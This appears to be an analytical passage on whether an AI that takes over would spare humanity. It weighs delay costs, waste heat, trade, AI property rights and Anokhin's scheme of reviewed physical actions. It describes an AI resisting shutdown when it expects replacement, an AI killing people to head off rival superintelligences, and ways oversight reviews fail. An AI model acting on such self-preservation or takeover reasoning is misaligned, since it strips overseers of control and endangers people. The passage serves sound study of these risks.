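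In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by something like a month rather than a year. How much a month's delay matters would depend on what the system values and whether it has rivals.

| Situation | Cost of a month's delay |
|---|---|
| The system values 5 billion years of sunlight equally | 0.0000000017% of the total |
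| It values each year at 90% of the year before | 0.9% of the total |
| It has an equal rival, and both double every year | Its share falls from 50% to 48.6% |
| It has an equal rival, and both double every month | Its share falls from 50% to 33% |

A patient system with no rivals would lose less by waiting a month than by giving up Earth's sunlight forever, but a system that values each year at 90% of the last would lose about 19 million times as much by waiting. Impatience therefore makes a system more dangerous here, because people need it to wait, whereas it made a wireheading system less dangerous.

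Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason people would die after an AI takeover. Moving a few days faster barely increases the total resources available, but it can greatly increase one competitor's share. Soares doubted that such fights would last long, because he expected that a single AI could gain a decisive advantage. But even a short race could do great harm if the competitors' factories were still on Earth.

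### Waste heat

AI systems could also make Earth unlivable without wanting anything that people have. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, whether or not producing it releases carbon dioxide. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimated how long energy use could grow before this heat became a danger. In their simple model, a planet warms until it gives off as much energy as it takes in, and the fractional rise in its temperature is

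ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1,

where T₀ is the original temperature in kelvin, Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of the sunlight above the atmosphere, and A is the fraction of it that the planet reflects. For Earth, S is 1,360 watts per square metre and A is about 0.3. Waste heat now comes to only about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added.

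Balbi and Lingam considered two levels of dangerous warming. Rapid warming of about 6°C might cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide, and about 42°C could cause the planet to lose its water. They concluded that if energy use grew by around 1% a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. They counted from the start of exponential growth, which for Earth was around 1800, so more than 200 of those years have passed.

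The table applies their formula to the world's energy use in 2022, about 20 terawatts. The last row uses the fastest growth in Binder's model of a robot economy.

| Growth in energy use | Years from 2022 to 6°C of warming | Years from 2022 to 42°C |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 626 | 840 |
| 2% a year | 315 | 422 |
| 3% a year | 211 | 283 |
| Doubling every year | 9 | 12 |

Waste heat won't matter until the distant future at ordinary growth rates, but it could become a problem within a decade at a robot economy's fastest rate. Shortages of land or equipment might well stop that growth first. Warming Earth by 6°C would take about 10,000 terawatts, 50 times the power of the system that runs on 1% of the sunlight. The model leaves out climate feedbacks, which Balbi and Lingam expect would increase the warming.

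Switching to solar power would reduce the added heat only if the panels were efficient enough. Sunlight warms the ground anyway, so a panel adds heat only by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected. If panels were black and perfectly efficient, they would add heat equal to 30% of the power they supplied, which would postpone the danger by about 120 years at 1% growth. But panels that turn only a fifth of the sunlight into electricity have to cover five times the area, so they add one and a half times as much heat as the electricity they supply. In the 1% example, that would warm Earth by about 0.2°C.

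Computers in space would give off their heat there, so a system with the goal of keeping Earth cool would have a good reason to move, as Svedic expected. A system without that goal might stay, because warming that ruined harvests would do little to a data centre beyond raising its cooling costs. Christiano considered the side effects of rapid industrial growth a more important and more plausible threat than collectors around the Sun.

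### Would fighting people be costly?

How much an AI system could lose in a conflict with humans depends on how strong each side is. A system that relies on human engineers and power stations could lose everything in a war, while one with its own robots and power supply would risk much less. Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources.

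If he is right, a strong system could either defeat people or leave them alone using few resources. Soares suggested that it might not leave them alone because people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a real rival. He thought killing people would probably be easier than watching them well enough to prevent this.

A commenter replied that several AI guards per person would use little energy compared with a human body. Whether that is true depends on the hardware. If each person had three guards, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, the guards would draw 15 terawatts on current machines, about three-quarters of the world's energy use. On chips at the estimated efficiency limit for conventional designs, they would draw about 80 gigawatts, a tenth of what human bodies need. The energy needed to guard people could therefore become small, but perhaps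 only some time after an AI system first had reason to fear a rival.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) supports Svedic's warning about control. It points out that the law treats AI systems as their owners' property. If a company's AI shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company has good reason to switch the first one off. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to attack it. But if people gave up control, they would remove only this motive. The AI could still want the land and worry about what people might build next.

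### A slight concern for people

Since sparing people could take so few resources, Christiano thought the main question was whether an AI system would care about them even slightly. Humanity earns about $100 trillion a year, and a trillionth of that is about $100. People spend far more than that on protecting nature, and they would give up more than that for fictional characters or gods they don't believe in. Christiano expected advanced AI to have similarly messy preferences, and knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it wouldn't care about people at all. He thought an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

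Soares agreed that an AI system might well care a little about something resembling people, but he doubted that this would save existing people. Humans who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to prevent wild animals from suffering, and an AI system might likewise replace people with something it liked better. He added that his post was about an AI with no concern for people at all, and that getting an AI to care even a tiny amount in the right way is nearly as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

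The two disagree more about the psychology of a superintelligent system than about resources, and neither had much evidence about how such a system would feel towards people. Christiano's argument makes certainty of extinction hard to defend, but it doesn't make survival likely, because a system could also have preferences that lead it to harm people. He mentioned systems that particularly want to turn Earth into a data centre, and systems that dislike people.

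A slight concern for people may also be too weak when it matters most. Suppose a system values people's survival at a millionth of everything it could ever have. Once it controlled the Sun, it would value their survival more than 2,000 times as much as the sunlight that reaches Earth. But if it valued each year at 90% of the one before, it wouldn't accept a month's delay to keep Earth livable, because the delay would reduce the value of everything it could have by 0.9%, far more than a millionth. People might therefore die out before the system controlled the Sun.

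### What people could sell

People might also survive because an AI system gained from trading with them. The usual argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky describes two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make them and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

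As Yudkowsky points out, this arithmetic assumes that the Sylvanians survive whatever happens. It compares trading with not trading and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia takes Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate.

The same calculation for people depends on the value of the land that feeds them. Suppose a hectare of solar panels produces electricity worth $20,000 a year. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, so panels on one person's share would earn $4,000 a year. If that person's work is worth $10,000 a year to an AI system, the system gains more by leaving the field alone and trading with the person. If the work is worth only $1,000, the system gains more by covering the field with panels, even though the person still has a comparative advantage in something.

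Cheap energy from space would help protect people by lowering the price of electricity, provided it arrived before an AI system took the land. If the price fell to a tenth, the panels would earn only $400, and the person whose work was worth $1,000 would again be worth feeding.

### Contracts and property

A system that had to buy the land would face a different choice, because the owner could refuse to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue would also make people safer. They start from a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

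Contracts let the two sides make a series of small deals. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other cheated. Each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals, each has earned more from peace than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which they say would generally just increase the number of deals needed. But with heavy discounting, no number of deals is enough. If each deal is worth δ times the one before, an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. A system that traded every day could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer peace, while one that traded once a year could discount it by no more than 0.06%.

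Peace also depends on trust. Even with contracts, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If the deals would eventually be worth 6,000 to each side, keeping the peace is the better choice only if each side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the deals were worth 10,000, that threshold would fall to one in six.

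Courts couldn't enforce a contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other, because a breach would leave no court to sue in. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on ordinary trade being too valuable to lose. They cite evidence that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict, and that Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. But those groups needed each other and had roughly similar abilities. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would stop protecting people once people had sold their useful resources and their work had no value to AI.

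### Living worlds as a source of information

*Dreams of AIXI* suggests a reason for AI systems to spare Earth even if they were not kind and did not need human labour. Cannell imagined that the first advanced civilisation in the galaxy would study every planet with life and use simulations to predict what would develop there. For such a civilisation, a living world would hold information worth preserving. Earth's plants, animals and cultures are the result of about 4 billion years of history that nobody could repeat. A perfect simulation of Earth would need at least as much mass as the planet, so replacing Earth with one would save no matter.

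A system might need much less than a complete model, though. The DNA sequences of everyone alive would fit into about 6 exabytes, which large data centres can already store. After recording the genomes, scanning some brains and copying the libraries, a system might expect to learn very little more from the original. It could also keep a few thousand people on a reserve and continue studying them. Being interesting would not guarantee kind treatment either. The civilisation Cannell describes uses its predictions to decide where to intervene, and one of the interventions he lists is removing undesirable civilisations.

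The argument is stronger because a system can't predict which questions it will be trying to answer in a million years, and it can't recover what it has destroyed. If sparing Earth takes only one two-billionth of its resources, even a small chance of a valuable discovery could justify doing so. Like slight concern for people, this reason is strongest for a patient system that already has plenty of energy elsewhere.

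### Slowing down physical actions

In *Why Civilization Goes Virtual* (January 2026), Anokhin proposed a way to protect civilisation that wouldn't depend on every AI system having good motives. He starts from Nick Bostrom's idea that someone may invent a technology so destructive and easy to use that a single person could end civilisation. Suppose 10 billion people or AI agents each have a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of using it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 1% a year and more than 99.99% over 1,000 years.

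Watching everyone all the time might reduce the danger, but it would greatly restrict freedom, and some attacks might still be too quick to stop. Anokhin suggests that most intelligent beings could instead live as software. They could talk, play and run simulations freely, because the operators of a virtual world can limit each program's computing power, shut a program down, and restore backups. Only actions in the physical world would need strict control. Robots would mostly run fixed scripts, every action would be logged, and several independent minds would have to approve anything important. For example, an agent would have to wait for a review before changing a data-centre robot's software.

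Such reviews could work well if the reviewers made independent mistakes. If each of five reviewers has a 1% chance of approving a disastrous action, and three must approve it, the chance of approval is about one in 100,000. If the five are copies of one AI system with the same flaw, the chance is still close to 1%. Anokhin therefore wants a diverse group, with several randomly chosen minds sharing control of any robot that has to operate out of contact.

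The reviewers would protect people's land only if their rules gave it some weight. Otherwise, a committee of software minds could follow every step, spend ten years on the review, and still approve a plan to cover the farmland with solar panels. Almost everything people with bodies do is a physical action, so either the rules would exempt them, which would leave the original danger in place, or they would live under the surveillance that Anokhin wants to avoid.

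Anokhin doesn't say who would enforce the rules. An enforcer would have to control every robot, factory and laboratory able to do serious damage, including any built in secret. It would also have to stop competitors from skipping the reviews, since a country or AI system that skipped them would grow faster than the rest. Governments might be able to do this while people still run the chip factories and power stations, but they would have to agree with one another first. If AI systems later enforced the rules, people would depend on those systems to apply the rules to themselves.
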